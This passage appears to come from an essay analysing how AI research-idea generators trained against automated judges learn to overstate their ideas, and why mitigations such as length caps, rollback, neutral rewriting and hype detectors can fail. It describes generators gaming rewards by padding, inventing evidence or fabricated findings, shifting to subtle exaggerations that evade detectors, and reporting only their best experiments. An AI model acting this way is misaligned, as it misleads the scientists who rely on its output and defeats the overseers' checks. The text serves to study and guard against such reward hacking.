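The simplest is a length cap. Journals also limit abstracts and funders limit proposals, but hype grew under those limits anyway. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, but a generator can respond by fitting more into each sentence. That may be one reason the experts found the trained generator's plans less clear. The critics of Wen and colleagues suspected a similar effect in the programming task, where a limit of 384 tokens may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to check.

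Comparing ideas with a known answer does more to discourage hype, because enthusiastic wording earns almost no reward. But a generator could combine several popular methods in one proposal to raise the chance that one of them matches. The final judge in *Debate as Reward* might accept such a proposal, because it is instructed to accept an idea when some main parts match and others differ. Comparison with a known answer also gives a truly original idea the same zero as nonsense, so it trains the generator to guess what the field was about to publish. Goel and colleagues' requirements allow more originality, but also more padding.

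An answer key is also available only during training. Once scientists ask the generator open questions, nothing checks whether it still describes its ideas modestly. The experts who rated ideas for the 30 open questions scored the quality of the ideas, not whether the generator overstated them.

Developers can also return to an earlier version of the generator when quality starts to fall, which a scientific field can't do. Rollback worked for Goel and colleagues insofar as experts liked the version they kept, but nobody asked experts about the later versions. Rollback also depends on having a better judge than the one used in training. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as that judge and would need human experts.

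If both judges have the same weakness, their scores will rise together, and comparing them won't reveal it. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can also fail to remove a problem that began early. At step 100, before the overall scores diverged, the experts already found the untrained model's plans more feasible in nearly two thirds of comparisons.

Another approach, used in Gu and colleagues' system, is to have a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the judge sees it. If this works perfectly, bold wording has no effect on the reward, so training makes it neither more nor less common. The ideas that scientists read will still contain whatever hype the generator started with.

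A faithful rewrite also has to keep the content, including an invented result or a promise of an expensive study. If the 40% figure is invented, "This revolutionary method cuts errors by 40%" is still false after the rewrite removes "revolutionary".

An unfaithful rewrite could be worse. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, a rewriter meant to improve a paper added an experiment that never took place. A rewriter that tidies up a vague idea might likewise invent specifics, and the generator would get credit for them. This would repeat the placeholder exploit, with the rewriter supplying the missing detail instead of the judge. Developers could test for this easily by giving the rewriter a few empty templates and checking whether it returns ideas.

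Hype detectors are the most direct restraint. The simplest version subtracts points for words on a list such as the NIH one. But Batalo and colleagues' annotators judged only 36% of the uses of "novel" to be promotional, so a penalty on the word would mostly penalize non-promotional uses. A generator could also switch to words that aren't on the list.

James and colleagues' method is more ambitious, since it compares a paper's claims with the evidence in the same paper. A generator that writes whole papers can close the gap between the two by making the claims more modest or by inventing stronger evidence. Inventing evidence would probably earn more reward if the judge also gives impressive results higher scores. This is plausible because Bou and colleagues' generator made up preliminary findings when its reward depended on resembling real grant abstracts.

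Either kind of detector's accuracy on existing papers is a poor guide to how it will do in training, because the people who wrote those papers weren't trying to beat it. Suppose a generator makes 100 exaggerated claims, and a detector catches the 90 blunt ones but misses the 10 subtle ones. If each round of training halves the number of blunt claims and doubles the number of subtle ones, after three rounds there will be about 11 blunt claims and 80 subtle ones. The total will have fallen only to about 91, but the detector will catch 12% of the exaggerations instead of 90%. A developer who looked only at the number of detected claims would conclude that hype had fallen by almost 90%.

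Detectors would be harder to fool if they used evidence the generator can't edit, such as automatic experiment logs. A detector could then check a claim that a method cuts errors by 40% against the recorded error rates. This works only for research that leaves such a record, and the generator could still run 20 experiments and report only the best one. To catch that, the detector would need all 20 logs.
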